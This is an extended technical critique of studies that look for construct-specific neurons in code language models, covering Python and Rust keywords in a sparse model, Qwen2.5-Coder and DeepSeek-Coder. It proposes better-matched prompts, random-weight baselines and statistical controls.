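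The problem is milder for other constructs. A loop whose body is a function call ends in a parenthesis, while a string ends in a quotation mark, and neither token has much to do with loops.

The unrelated code after some constructs varies the endings of the concept prompts, but it can also put the last token several lines past the loop, where keeping information about the loop might be of little use to the model.

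Some evidence suggests that neurons of this kind don't drive the results at the higher thresholds. A neuron that responds to one ending would be active on only some of the checker prompts, so its label would usually depend on C. In the sparse model, the average concept fraction barely changed with C when ε was 0.1 or 0.5. This evidence is limited because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and C wouldn't affect the label of a neuron that responds only to an ending absent from the checker prompts. Wilam has released the prompts, so other researchers can count the endings in each set and repeat the comparison on prompts with the same final token.

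### Making the final token the same

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) recommends choosing the rule for selecting tokens in advance and applying it to both classes, so that a mismatch in position or format can't separate them. Wilam already does this by taking the last token of every prompt. But the last tokens differ between the two sets, and they have to match as well.

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) suggests a way to check whether a feature responds to a token's position rather than to the token itself. Some features in that study seemed to respond to the pronoun at the start of sentences like "I saw the cute cat". When the researchers put "1." in front, the features became active on the number instead, so they had been responding to the first position.

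The equivalent here is to add the same line, such as `total = 0`, to the end of every concept and checker prompt and read the activations at that line's last token. Any difference in activations between the two sets must then come from earlier in the snippet.

The signal will probably be weaker at a token that every prompt shares. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined how a Qwen3 model represents short-term and long-term choices. The researchers read the activations first at a newline that ended every prompt, then at the last token of the choice itself. Between the two positions, the length of the vector separating the two kinds of choice rose from 2.62 to 30.30, and the best probe's accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2%. The paper describes the first vector as essentially noise, but 93% accuracy suggests that a good deal of information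 had reached the newline. Some of the increase may also have come from the particular words at the end of each choice.

Another option is to read at the keyword itself. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does something similar for English, reading each word at its own position and using the last piece when the tokenizer splits it. For `break`, `continue` and `pass`, this loses nothing, because the keyword is the whole statement. For a for loop it loses a lot:

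| Where to read | What the model has processed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| `for` | the code before the loop and the keyword | no loop variable, collection or body yet |
| the colon | the loop variable and the collection too | no body yet, and other constructs also have colons |
| the last token of the body | the whole loop | the token differs between snippets unless the prompts match |
| a line added to every prompt | the whole loop and the added line | the model may no longer carry the information |

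The docstring prompt from the previous section avoids most of these drawbacks. If the tokenizer splits the quoted loop and a real one the same way, we can compare activations on identical tokens at the keyword, the colon and the end of the body. A difference that first appears at `for` would suggest that the model has used the opening quotation marks to tell text from code. A further difference that appears only at the colon or in the body is more likely to be a response to the loop's parts.

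## What the comparison found in three code models

The sparse Python model does have neurons that separate a construct from its keyword, but they are a minority. In the May study, Wilam examined 106 concepts (43 constructs and 63 builtins), of which 58 have a keyword that makes the test possible. With ε at 0.001 and C at 80%, the average concept fractions were:

| Layer | 6 modular constructs | 18 other constructs with keywords | 34 builtins |
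|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 23.4% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 17.6% | 6.1% | 2.6% |

Among neurons that are active on a construct in every context, the fraction that are not active on the bare keyword is highest for the modular constructs (the two kinds of import, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`). It peaks at 30.4% in layer 5, so even there about 70% of these neurons are also active on the bare keyword. The fraction never reaches 10% for the other constructs, such as loops, if statements and function definitions, and stays below 5% for builtins.

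Those 70% aren't necessarily keyword detectors. Wilam used no prompts that lack both the construct and the keyword, so a neuron active on all Python code also counts as shared. Removing such neurons first would raise the fractions, perhaps by different amounts in different groups.

The concept fraction is 8.1% at layer 0 and falls to almost nothing at layer 1, which is odd if it measures how far the model has worked out the syntax. Gao and colleagues found that neurons this early can depend on the current token alone, so the layer 0 figure may reflect the different final tokens in the two sets of prompts.

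Constructs have a higher average fraction than builtins at all nine settings. Each cell below gives the figure for constructs first, averaged over the layers:

| ε | C = 20% | C = 50% | C = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% and 0.4% | 3.4% and 1.2% | 8.3% and 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 8.5% and 1.5% | 8.5% and 1.5% | 8.5% and 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% and 0.5% | 9.9% and 0.5% | 9.8% and 0.3% |

This gap is the May study's most dependable result, though its size is uncertain. Constructs lead by a factor of about 3 at one setting and about 30 at another, while Wilam's own list of checked claims gives a factor of 4 to 9.

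A low figure for builtins is expected. `print` is a `Name` node in Python's syntax tree, like any variable, so there is little grammar for a model to represent beyond the word itself. Wilam adds that intersecting the masks over many constructs removes whatever role the builtin had in each.

The missing pairings of constructs and builtins are still a problem. The dataset card on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, doesn't explain why they are missing. The 1,276 pairings don't divide evenly among 43 constructs, so some constructs must have had more builtins than others. If `break` and `pass` had fewer builtins than `for`, their filter was weaker, and that alone could raise their fractions. The mask files name every pairing, so anyone can count the builtins for each construct.

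### Ten neurons out of sixteen

The abstract of the May study gives a much higher figure than any in the tables above: concept-only neurons make up "up to 62.5%" of the most strongly active ones. That figure comes from layer 5 with the highest threshold, ε at 0.5, and C at 80%. These are the counts behind it:

| Group | Concept-only | Shared | Total | Concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 modular constructs | 10 | 6 | 16 | 62.5% |
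| 18 other constructs | 32 | 23 | 55 | 58.2% |
| 34 builtins | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0.0% |

The six modular constructs have 16 neurons in total, fewer than three each on average, in a layer of 2,048. If one of the ten concept-only neurons had been shared instead, the fraction would have been 56%, below that of the other constructs. So at this setting the study gives no real evidence that modular constructs are more separable from their keywords than loops or if statements. The fraction is also for a single layer, whereas the average for constructs over all eight layers at the same setting is 9.8%.

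A simpler explanation for the shared column may be a single neuron that is strongly active on nearly all Python code. There are six shared neurons for six modular constructs and 36 for 34 builtins, or about one per concept. These are group totals, so a neuron in several masks presumably counts several times, and one such neuron would produce almost exactly these numbers. If that is what happened, leaving it out would turn 10 of 16 into 10 of 10 for the modular constructs and leave most builtins with no neurons.

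It would also weaken another of Wilam's findings, that each concept has dedicated circuitry. Wilam infers this because all 106 universal masks contain at least one neuron at every setting, while intersecting random masks would leave nothing. But a neuron that is always active would survive any intersection without being dedicated to a concept.

### Six constructs that group together

Wilam also compared which neurons the constructs use, measuring overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The score ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Ward linkage, a clustering procedure, then started with each concept in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger least increased the spread within groups.

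When the concepts were divided into four groups at layer 3, the six modular constructs formed one group. This pattern was weaker in later layers. At layer 5, where their concept fraction was highest, the six were spread over at least two groups, although Wilam reports that they remained closer to one another than to other concepts. In a test of how far each concept stands out, `break` passed in three of the eight layers, followed by `from ... import` and `assert`. The other three constructs tied with a wider set of concepts.

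The six constructs have little in common in function. For example, `break` leaves a loop and `import` loads a module. But they all lack a nested body, so Wilam concludes that the model organises constructs by computational structure and not by meaning.

Like `assert total`, the line `return total` is complete in one statement and has no nested body, and Python's grammar classes both as simple statements. Yet Wilam groups `return` with loops and function definitions, among constructs that need bodies, targets or other structural dependencies. `assert` depends on an expression at least as much as `return` does, so the property that is supposed to explain the cluster also applies to a construct outside it.

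The prompts may have helped create the cluster. Wilam reads the activations only at the last token, and a snippet that tests a one-line statement can end on that statement, whereas a for loop ends with its body. `break`, `continue` and `pass` also can't contain a builtin, so the snippets that pair them with `range` or `list` have to put the builtin on another line. Constructs whose prompts have similar layouts could easily end up with similar masks. Giving `return` the same layout and repeating the clustering would test this.

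Using absolute values can also inflate the similarity between masks. For example, Neuronpedia describes a unit that is most strongly positive on the keyword `for` and most strongly negative on the builtin `sorted`. Such a unit would count as active on both.

Wilam arranges all 106 concepts in four tiers: constructs without a keyword, then modular constructs, then other constructs with keywords, and finally builtins. The top tier has no measured concept fraction because its 19 constructs have no checker prompts. Of the other three tiers, the builtins are clearly last. At layer 5, modular constructs lead the other constructs with keywords at both the lowest and the highest threshold, but at the highest their lead is based on only 16 neurons.

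### The same test in Qwen and DeepSeek

The July study repeated the comparison in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, which has 32. It covered the same 58 Python concepts and 57 from Rust, a language whose compiler checks types and memory use strictly. With ε at 0.5, Wilam reports these average concept fractions:

| Group | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
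|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular constructs | 31.4% | 14.4% | 29.4% | 26.4% |
| Other constructs | 9.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 21.3% |
| Python builtins or Rust objects | 2.4% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

In Qwen, the Python groups rank in the same order as in the sparse model, with large differences between them. In DeepSeek, the top two are reversed, but they differ by less than one percentage point, so it is safer to conclude that DeepSeek shows no advantage for modular constructs than that it shows one for the others. In Python, only the gap between constructs and builtins appears in all three models.

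Wilam compared the models concept by concept using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between Qwen and DeepSeek was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, which is moderate agreement and far more than chance would produce. Some of the agreement in Python must come from the 34 builtins ranking low in both models. The Rust figure is more informative because its three groups have similar averages, so most of the agreement must come from differences between individual concepts.

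Wilam concludes that the programming language and the prediction task determine which constructs get their own neurons. This is plausible, but the prompts could also explain why the models agree. If the concept prompts for `import` happen to differ more from their checker prompts than those for `if` do, `import` will tend to rank higher in any model tested with them. Repeating the comparison with prompts written from different templates could separate the two explanations. If the ranking depends on the constructs, it should stay the same.

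The models differed much more in where the concept fraction was highest. In Qwen it peaked around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust, roughly two-thirds of the way up. In DeepSeek it peaked at layers 6 to 7 for both languages, about a fifth of the way up. Wilam describes this as a gap of 12 to 13 layers in both languages, although the gap for Rust is 10 or 11 by these figures.

The fraction and activity can peak at different layers, as Wilam points out, and in DeepSeek the two peaks are far apart. DeepSeek's universal masks for the six modular Python constructs are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12, and then grow steadily. So at layers 6 and 7, at least for these six, the fraction comes from very small masks, where a few neurons can change it a lot. The figure of 10 of 16 has the same weakness. Reporting the number of neurons at each layer beside the fraction would let readers judge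 how far to trust DeepSeek's early peak.

In Qwen, the masks for the same six constructs, and no other Python concepts, spike early, at layers 2 and 3. Wilam counts this as a replication of the cluster. The absence of a nested body explains the Rust results less well. The only Rust concepts with the pattern in Qwen are `use`, which imports names, and `super`, which refers to the parent module. Rust's `break` and `continue` need no nested body either, but they don't have the pattern, and `super` isn't a statement, only part of a path such as `super::config`. Something connected with modules may explain the two Rust keywords instead.

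### Why Rust scores higher

Averaged over all concepts, the fraction in Qwen is 7.4% for Python and 21.5% for Rust (2.91 times as high). In DeepSeek, it is 9.7% for Python and 20.1% for Rust (2.07 times as high). Wilam describes this as Rust constructs getting two to three times as much concept-specific circuitry, and attributes it to the design of the language.

But builtins and objects make up more than half of both inventories, and they account for most of the rise. Weighting the averages in the table by the number of concepts in each group gives the following:

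| | Qwen, Python to Rust | DeepSeek, Python to Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Constructs only | 14.6% to 24.3% (1.7 times) | 14.9% to 22.8% (1.5 times) |
| Builtins and objects | 2.4% to 20.0% (8.3 times) | 6.0% to 18.5% (3.1 times) |

For constructs, the increase is closer to one and a half times than to two or three, and modular constructs in Qwen show no increase.

The second row needs an explanation. Wilam treats the near-zero fractions for Python builtins as a sign that the method works, because a builtin is little more than its name. Rust's library types are also names, yet they score about as high as Rust's constructs. The models may represent more about `Vec` than its spelling, since Rust code often has to state types explicitly and `Vec` usually comes with another type in angle brackets. Or the Rust concept prompts may differ from the Rust checker prompts in some general way that raises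 every fraction. The near-zero results for ownership symbols such as `&` are some evidence against this second explanation, but `&` is so common in Rust that a neuron responding to it could easily be active on both sets of prompts.

Wilam's explanation is that a model can rely on a keyword when the keyword is unambiguous, and that Rust's stricter syntax makes its keywords less ambiguous than Python's. The increases for individual constructs are meant to support this. The fraction is 7.2 times as high in Rust as in Python for `return`, 5.1 times for `for`, and 4.4 times for `if`. The increases for `while`, `break` and `continue` are modest, and the fraction for imports is lower in Rust.

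The explanation fits `return` badly. The word has the same spelling and a single grammatical role in both languages, and programmers can write it in comments and strings equally easily in both, so its ambiguity should hardly change, but it has the largest increase. The explanation doesn't fit `for` much better, since Python uses it in loops and comprehensions, while Rust uses it in loops and in lines like `impl Display for Point`, which give a type a new ability. Only `if` fits reasonably well, because in Python it also appears in conditional expressions and comprehensions.

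Wilam pairs ambiguity with a second factor, structural distinctiveness, which could explain the result for `return` if Rust's braces and semicolons make its surroundings easier to recognise. But the study doesn't measure either factor separately from the concept fractions, so the two factors could be used to explain almost any result. A fairer test would count how often each keyword occurs outside its construct in a large body of real Python and Rust code, then check whether those counts predict the fractions.

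The large ratios also have an arithmetical cause. The Rust averages all lie between about 18% and 30%, while the Python averages go as low as 2.4%. If most Rust concepts score around 20%, the concepts with the lowest Python scores must show the largest increases. For example, if `return` scored 22% in Rust, the average for its group in Qwen, an increase of 7.2 times would put its Python score at about 3%. The low Python score would then need explaining, since the Rust score would be ordinary.

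### Rust's types and traits

The most surprising cluster in the July study involves names that look nothing alike in code. At layer 14 of Qwen, Wilam found that nine Rust concepts use many of the same concept-only neurons: `Enum`, `Send`, `Option`, `Iterator`, `Copy`, `Eq`, `Drop`, `Debug` and `ToString`. Seven of these are traits, which are named abilities that a type can have. For example, `Copy` means the program can duplicate a value by copying its bits, and `Debug` means it can print the value for a programmer to inspect. The other two are `Option`, a type for values that may be absent, and `Enum`, which stands for the keyword that defines a type by listing its variants.

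The average Jaccard similarity within this group was 0.535. To see how likely that was by chance, Wilam ran a permutation test, drawing random groups of the same size 10,000 times. They averaged 0.112, and fewer than one in a thousand were as similar as the group of nine. Three other groups did less well:

| Group | Average similarity | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Types and traits | 0.535 | below 0.001 |
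| Data definition | 0.199 | 0.035 |
| Memory and ownership | 0.190 | 0.044 |
| Control flow and modules | 0.129 | 0.292 |

Wilam calls the middle two marginal, and a correction for testing four groups at once would remove both.

The p-values are too low because the four groups came from clustering the same masks. Clustering puts similar concepts together, so its groups will usually beat random ones even when there is no deeper reason for the similarity. The group of nine, with a similarity almost five times the random average, may well still beat random groups in a test that fixes the membership in advance and uses new prompts. The random groups should also have neuron sets about as large as those of the group being tested, since large sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contained 70% of a layer's neurons would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.54.

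The name "types and traits" is more doubtful, because `Display`, `Default` and `Hash` are also traits but ended up in the data-definition group. Wilam says that the nine belong together because of their role in Rust's type system, which is invisible in the surface syntax. A model that grouped names by that role would be expected to put `Display` and `Debug` together, since they do nearly the same job of turning a value into text. DeepSeek shows no types-and-traits cluster, so for now the finding is limited to one layer of one model.

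### Other evidence on where syntax is

In earlier work, *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* trained probes to predict syntax tree nodes from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Fine syntactic detail was hardest to recover in the middle layers, where changing a program's wording and syntax also altered the representation least. DeepSeek's early peak fits the study's conclusion that language-specific syntax is mainly in the lower layers, but Qwen's late peak doesn't, even though the study included a larger model from the same family.

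Wilam cites that study as a result about a single model and argues that the location of syntax varies from model to model. But the study reports the same general pattern in two models from different families, which is some evidence against that view. The results may differ mostly because the measurements do. A probe measures how much syntax can be read from a layer, whereas the concept fraction counts strongly active neurons in what a layer adds. So the fraction can peak late even if syntactic information is available much earlier. Wilam's own probes separated concept from checker prompts at every layer of the smaller Qwen.

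*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that are active mainly on one or two programming languages. In CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, most of these neurons were in the bottom layers, with a smaller peak about three-quarters of the way up, and those exclusive to one language tended to be near the top. This only partly agrees with the early location. The selection method also has a known weakness with code. Languages share keywords such as `for` and `while`, so a neuron that responds to a shared keyword can look independent of language, as *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* points out.

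Kargaran and colleagues also measured the layers at which keywords become probable in a model's prediction. They had the models translate code between languages and used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show which tokens would be most probable there. Keywords had almost no probability in the first half of the layers and began to rise sharply around layer 15. These probabilities are for the next token to be generated, so they don't conflict with a response at layer 6 to a construct earlier in the text.

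One example comes close to the construct-only case that standard Python can't provide. When CodeLlama was translating a for loop from Java to Rust and had to produce `..`, the Rust symbol for a range of numbers, its intermediate layers favoured words such as "range", "until" and "through". The model had apparently connected the symbol with words that have a similar meaning in English and other programming languages. None of these words is a keyword in Java or Rust, so the model was not simply copying a word from the source or preparing the right symbol. This is only one example, and it concerns the range inside the loop rather than the loop itself.

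## Checking that the difference is not caused by something else

A neuron can end up in the concept-only group without responding to the construct, either because it responds to something that usually accompanies the construct or because it passed the threshold by chance. Neurons that are active on all code can also make a mask look meaningful when it isn't. Most checks for these problems need only activations that were already recorded during the test.

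### Neurons that are active on all code

Wilam argues that the universal masks must reflect real concepts, because intersecting random masks of the same density would leave almost no neurons. This is correct for sparse masks. If each mask contains a random share d of a layer's N neurons, the intersection of k masks contains about N × dᵏ neurons. With 2,048 neurons and d at 0.25, intersecting the masks from ten contexts would leave an average of about 0.002 neurons.

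The argument fails when the masks are nearly full. Wilam repeats it in the July study, where some of Qwen's late-layer masks contain almost every neuron. With d at 0.99, thirty random masks would still have about 74% of the neurons in common.

Random masks are also the wrong comparison. Any two Python snippets share many features, such as names and punctuation. A neuron that responds to these features, or that has a large output whatever the input, remains in every intersection. So a mask that beats random vectors shows only that the model's activations on different snippets are correlated, which we would expect even if the model represented no constructs.

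A better comparison uses masks from the same model. We can take the mask for for loops with `range`, the mask for if statements with `list`, the mask for imports with `dict`, and so on, until there are as many masks as a real construct has contexts. Their intersection is the universal mask of an imaginary construct. We can build a thousand imaginary constructs this way and check whether the universal mask for the for loop is larger than theirs. We can also remove the neurons that appear in nearly all the imaginary masks before computing any concept fractions.

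This might remove many of the shared entries. With ε at 0.5 and C at 80%, a single always-active neuron could account for 58 of the 65 shared entries at layer 5. Intersecting the 63 released builtin masks would show whether there is such a neuron. A neuron in all of them was active for every pairing of a builtin with a construct, so it must also be in every construct's mask.

The builtin figures also provide some support for the method, because the builtins have no concept-only neurons at this layer and setting. A neuron that was active on every concept prompt but on no checker prompt, perhaps because the concept prompts are longer, would be in every builtin's universal mask and in no checker mask, so it would count as concept-only for the builtins too. The concept-only neurons for constructs must therefore respond to something that only some of the concept prompts contain. That could be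 the construct or something that many constructs share, such as an indented block.

We also need to test the checker masks by deliberately using the wrong keyword. If we compare the universal mask for the `for` loop with the checker mask for `import`, the comparison no longer removes the neurons that respond to the word "for", so the concept fraction should rise. If it hardly changes, the checker prompts for "for" were mostly removing neurons that respond to Python in general. This test also needs only the released masks.

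### Constructs that come with other constructs

A `break` statement normally sits inside a loop. A neuron that responds to loops will therefore be active on the concept prompts for `break` and inactive on `x = 42 # break`. It will count as concept-only for `break` even though it would respond just as strongly to a loop without a `break`.

To expose such a neuron, the checker prompt has to contain the loop but not the `break` statement:

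| Prompt | Loop | The word "break" | `break` statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for row in rows: break` | yes | yes | yes |
| `for row in rows: continue # break` | yes | yes | no |
| `for row in rows: continue` | yes | no | no |
| `x = 42 # break` | no | yes | no |

A loop detector is active on the first three prompts, and a detector for the word "break" is active on all but the third. A neuron that responds to the `break` statement should be active only on the first. The three prompts that contain "break" all end with it, so the final token can't explain a difference between them.

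`continue` is a good substitute because it is also a one-word statement that belongs in a loop. However, a neuron that responds to loop-control statements in general would look like a loop detector here. Replacing `continue` with a function call such as `log(row)` would distinguish the two kinds of neuron.

We can also try the opposite, a `break` without a loop. `ast.parse()` accepts this, and Python rejects it only later, when it compiles the tree. (The Python documentation gives a similar example, `return 42` outside a function.) A neuron that stays active on a lone `break` is probably not a loop detector. If the neuron becomes inactive, the result is harder to interpret, because the model will have seen very little code like this.

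The parser's leniency also raises a question about Wilam's prompts for `return`. About 40% of the concept prompts have the construct at the top level of the file. For a for loop, this keeps neurons that respond to functions out of the mask. But a top-level `return` is invalid Python. Either the `return` prompts include many invalid programs, or they all contain a function and the variation doesn't remove those neurons. Reading the released prompts would show which.

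Every concept prompt also contains a builtin. Intersecting over builtins removes a neuron that responds only to `range`, but not one that responds to any builtin. Of the five checker examples for `break`, only `print("break time")` contains a working builtin. At the highest threshold, the figures for builtins are evidence that such neurons do not explain the figure for constructs, because a neuron for builtins in general would count as concept-only for every builtin. At the lowest threshold, the average fraction for builtins reaches 4.9% in one layer, so such neurons could account for part of the figure for constructs. Putting a builtin in every checker prompt, as in `x = len(rows) # break`, would fix this.

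A script can find the other constructs that might explain the difference. It parses all of a keyword's concept prompts and checker prompts and counts how often each type of syntax node occurs in each set. Any type that is in most of the concept prompts but few of the checker prompts needs its own checker prompt.

### Neurons near the threshold

With C at 80%, a neuron has to be active on at least 40 of 50 prompts. A neuron that is active on 80% of all prompts, whether or not they contain the construct, doesn't distinguish the two sets. The number of prompts it is active on, out of 50, follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 40, so it has a probability of about 0.58 of reaching the threshold.

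With only one context, this neuron would pass on the concept prompts and fail on the checker prompts with a probability of 0.58 × 0.42, or 0.24, so about a quarter of such neurons would count as concept-only by chance.

Intersecting over contexts changes this, because the neuron has to pass in every one of them. If q is the probability of passing once and there are k contexts, the probability of counting as concept-only by chance is qᵏ(1 − q). This assumes that the neuron is equally likely to be active on every prompt, independently of the others. For neurons with different rates it gives:

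| Share of prompts the neuron is active on | Chance of passing once | Concept-only by chance, 1 context | Concept-only by chance, 20 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 24% | 0.001% |
| 87% | 95% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Using twenty contexts removes nearly all the neurons with a rate of 80%. Neurons with a rate of about 87% are now the most likely to get through by chance, but fewer than one in fifty of them do. If every neuron in a layer of 2,048 had that rate, about 37 would count as concept-only by chance, so the real number should be far lower.

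Even a few neurons included by luck would matter where the masks are tiny. At the highest threshold, the six modular constructs have ten concept-only neurons in total at layer 5. But with ε at 0.1 or 0.5, Wilam's average fractions barely change with C. This suggests that most neurons are active either on nearly all the prompts or on very few, so few are likely to be included by luck. With ε at 0.001, the average for constructs rises steeply with C, which means that many neurons must be active on an intermediate share of the prompts. The calculation matters more at this threshold, which is the one used for the 30.4% figure for modular constructs.

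Chance has a much larger effect on the token-only group. A neuron with a rate of 80% almost never gets into the universal mask, which requires at least twenty passes, but it gets into the checker mask 58% of the time. It then counts as token-only even though it doesn't respond to the keyword. So the size of the token-only group is a poor estimate of how many keyword detectors the model has.

Adding more contexts doesn't remove a systematic difference between the concept prompts and the checker prompts. For example, a neuron might be active on 95% of the concept prompts and 75% of the checker prompts. It would pass in all twenty contexts more than 99.9% of the time and fail on the checker prompts about 74% of the time, so it would usually count as concept-only. The construct might cause that gap of 20 percentage points, but so might the length of the prompts or the number of quotation marks.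 We can only distinguish these causes by using better-matched prompts.

### Splitting, shuffling and holding out prompts

The calculation above relies on an idealised neuron. To measure the noise in a real model, we can compare a construct with itself:

1. In each context, split the 50 concept prompts at random into two halves.
2. Build the universal mask from the first halves.
3. Draw 50 prompts from the second halves, across all the contexts, and treat them as if they were checker prompts.
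4. Compute the concept fraction as usual.

Both sets contain the construct, so the correct fraction is zero and anything above that is noise. Repeating this with a thousand random splits gives the range that noise can produce. If the fraction for `while` is 9% and random splits often reach 8%, the 9% is little evidence of a real difference. The estimate is slightly pessimistic, because with 25 prompts per context a neuron near the cutoff is more likely to pass or fail by luck.

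A related control is to shuffle the labels. We pool the concept prompts and checker prompts for a keyword, assign the labels at random while keeping the size of each group, and rebuild both masks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues that interpretability research needs proper statistical tests, gives the formula for turning such repetitions into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of repetitions that score at least as high as the real data) / (B + 1)

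Here B is the total number of repetitions. With 20 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

In this design, the shuffling control adds little to the splitting control. With 30 contexts there are 1,500 concept prompts and only 50 checker prompts, so a random set of 50 will contain fewer than two real checker prompts on average. Both controls are also easy to pass. Passing them shows that the two sets of prompts affect the model differently, which isn't surprising when one set is mostly one-line strings.

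A harder test is to hold out a category of checker prompts. For example, we build the checker mask without the comments, then count how many of the resulting concept-only neurons are active on the comments. Those neurons were labeled concept-only just because the mask left out comments. The count also gives some idea of how many concept-only neurons would be active in untested contexts, such as docstrings.

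The three string categories should be held out together, because if only one is held out, the other two can substitute for it. More prompts would also help. If the 50 checker prompts are divided equally among the five categories, each has only ten, so the result of the 80% rule depends on whether a neuron is active on seven prompts or eight. For the for loop, list comprehensions would be the most informative category to hold out, because `for` is still a working keyword in them.

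We can also test the method on neurons whose behaviour we know. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large learned set. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Without knowing the true features, we would have judged these three successful based on the 71%.

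For a divergence test, we would add invented neurons to the recorded activations. One might be active on the construct, another on the keyword, a third on everything, and a fourth only on a companion of the keyword, such as the loops around `break`. We would then check which group the method puts each one in. The fourth would expose the problem with companions.

### A model that has learned nothing

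One check is to run the whole analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. The copy has the same architecture and tokenizer but hasn't been trained on any code, so any difference the analysis finds in it can't come from having learned what a loop is. Neuroscientists did something equivalent in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

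The random copy's concept fraction can still be above zero. A random network turns different tokens into different vectors, and its attention mixes earlier tokens into the last position. Since the concept prompts and checker prompts contain different tokens, some neurons will be active on one set and not the other. The copy's fraction measures how much of the result comes from the text and the architecture alone, so the trained model's fraction is evidence of learning only to the extent that it is higher.

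Such a baseline can be high. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A second language model then described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. The score fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no token had a stable representation.

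The features were not really the same, however. In the trained models, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. In the random copies, they tended to remain active on one token or a few. This is almost the distinction that a divergence test is supposed to make, and the usual score missed it. (The gap in scores was also larger for the smallest models, so the baseline may be less of a problem for a model as small as Wilam's.)

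In an experiment closer to syntax, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trains probes to read parts of speech from each layer of BERT, an English language model, and compares them with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. The trained model does well compared with a baseline that always guesses the most common label, but only its middle layers do significantly better than the random copies, and by a much smaller margin. The paper explains that the other layers also contain the information, but much of it is already in each word's vector and survives a pass through random layers. The same concern applies to code models, because a Python keyword's usual role is at least as easy to tell from the word itself as an English word's is.

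Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the language model, for example by fixing the directions of its features at random. The partly random versions did about as well as the fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. So a good score on these measures doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

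Wilam reports no random-weight baseline for the sparse model. Such a baseline should keep the scale of the trained weights, because the activation threshold ε is fixed at 0.5. If the random copy's activations are ten times smaller than the original's, hardly any will exceed the threshold, and the comparison will be meaningless. Heap and colleagues kept the scale by drawing each random weight matrix with the same mean and variance as the trained one. By most of their measures, these random copies resembled the trained model more closely than the same model before training did.

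Most of the sparse model's weights are exactly zero, and Gao and colleagues treat each nonzero weight as a connection between two nodes. Filling the matrices with random numbers would connect everything to everything, so the control for this model needs to shuffle the existing weights within each matrix instead. This keeps the number of zeros and the scale of the weights the same.

The copy with random layers can either keep the trained embeddings, the table of starting vectors for the tokens, or have random ones too. Comparing the trained model with a copy that keeps them measures how much its later layers add to the embeddings, while using random embeddings measures the effect of training as a whole. The difference can be large. In another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names. It accounted for about 45% of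 the variation using the trained embeddings alone, and about 38% after they had passed through all the random layers.

Random copies could also show whether Qwen and DeepSeek rank the Python concepts similarly in the July study only because they received the same prompts. If a random copy of Qwen gives a ranking that correlates with DeepSeek's about as well as Qwen's own ranking does, the prompts explain the similarity. If the correlation is near zero, Wilam's explanation is much more plausible.

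Wilam's measurements took about 24 hours for two models and two languages, so twenty random copies for one model and one language would take around 120 hours. For the dense models, a control that takes much less computing is to apply a random rotation to the recorded vectors. This preserves all the distances between them but turns each neuron into a mixture of all the neurons. If the concept fraction stays the same, the individual neurons are not special, even if the layer as a whole represents the construct. The rotation would be less useful for the sparse model, because it would replace the exact zeros with small numbers.

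### Correcting for many comparisons

The salmon result came from testing many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The May study has 58 concepts with keywords, 8 layers and 9 settings, which gives 4,176 concept fractions. If we tested each at the 5% level and none of the effects were real, we would expect about 209 significant results.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 4,176 tests, each p-value would have to be below about 0.000012, which takes more than 83,000 repetitions. That is feasible with shuffled labels but impractical with random models, because each repetition requires building a new model. Choosing one layer and one setting in advance and testing only the 24 constructs reduces the number of repetitions to 479.

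With random models, it is more practical to record only the highest concept fraction that each copy produces for any construct at any layer. A fraction in the trained model that exceeds the highest value from all 20 copies is then significant at 0.048, however many constructs and layers we looked at. This works only if we set a minimum mask size beforehand. Otherwise, a mask in a random copy might contain a single neuron that happens to be inactive on the checker prompts. That mask's concept fraction would be 100%, which no fraction in the trained model could exceed.

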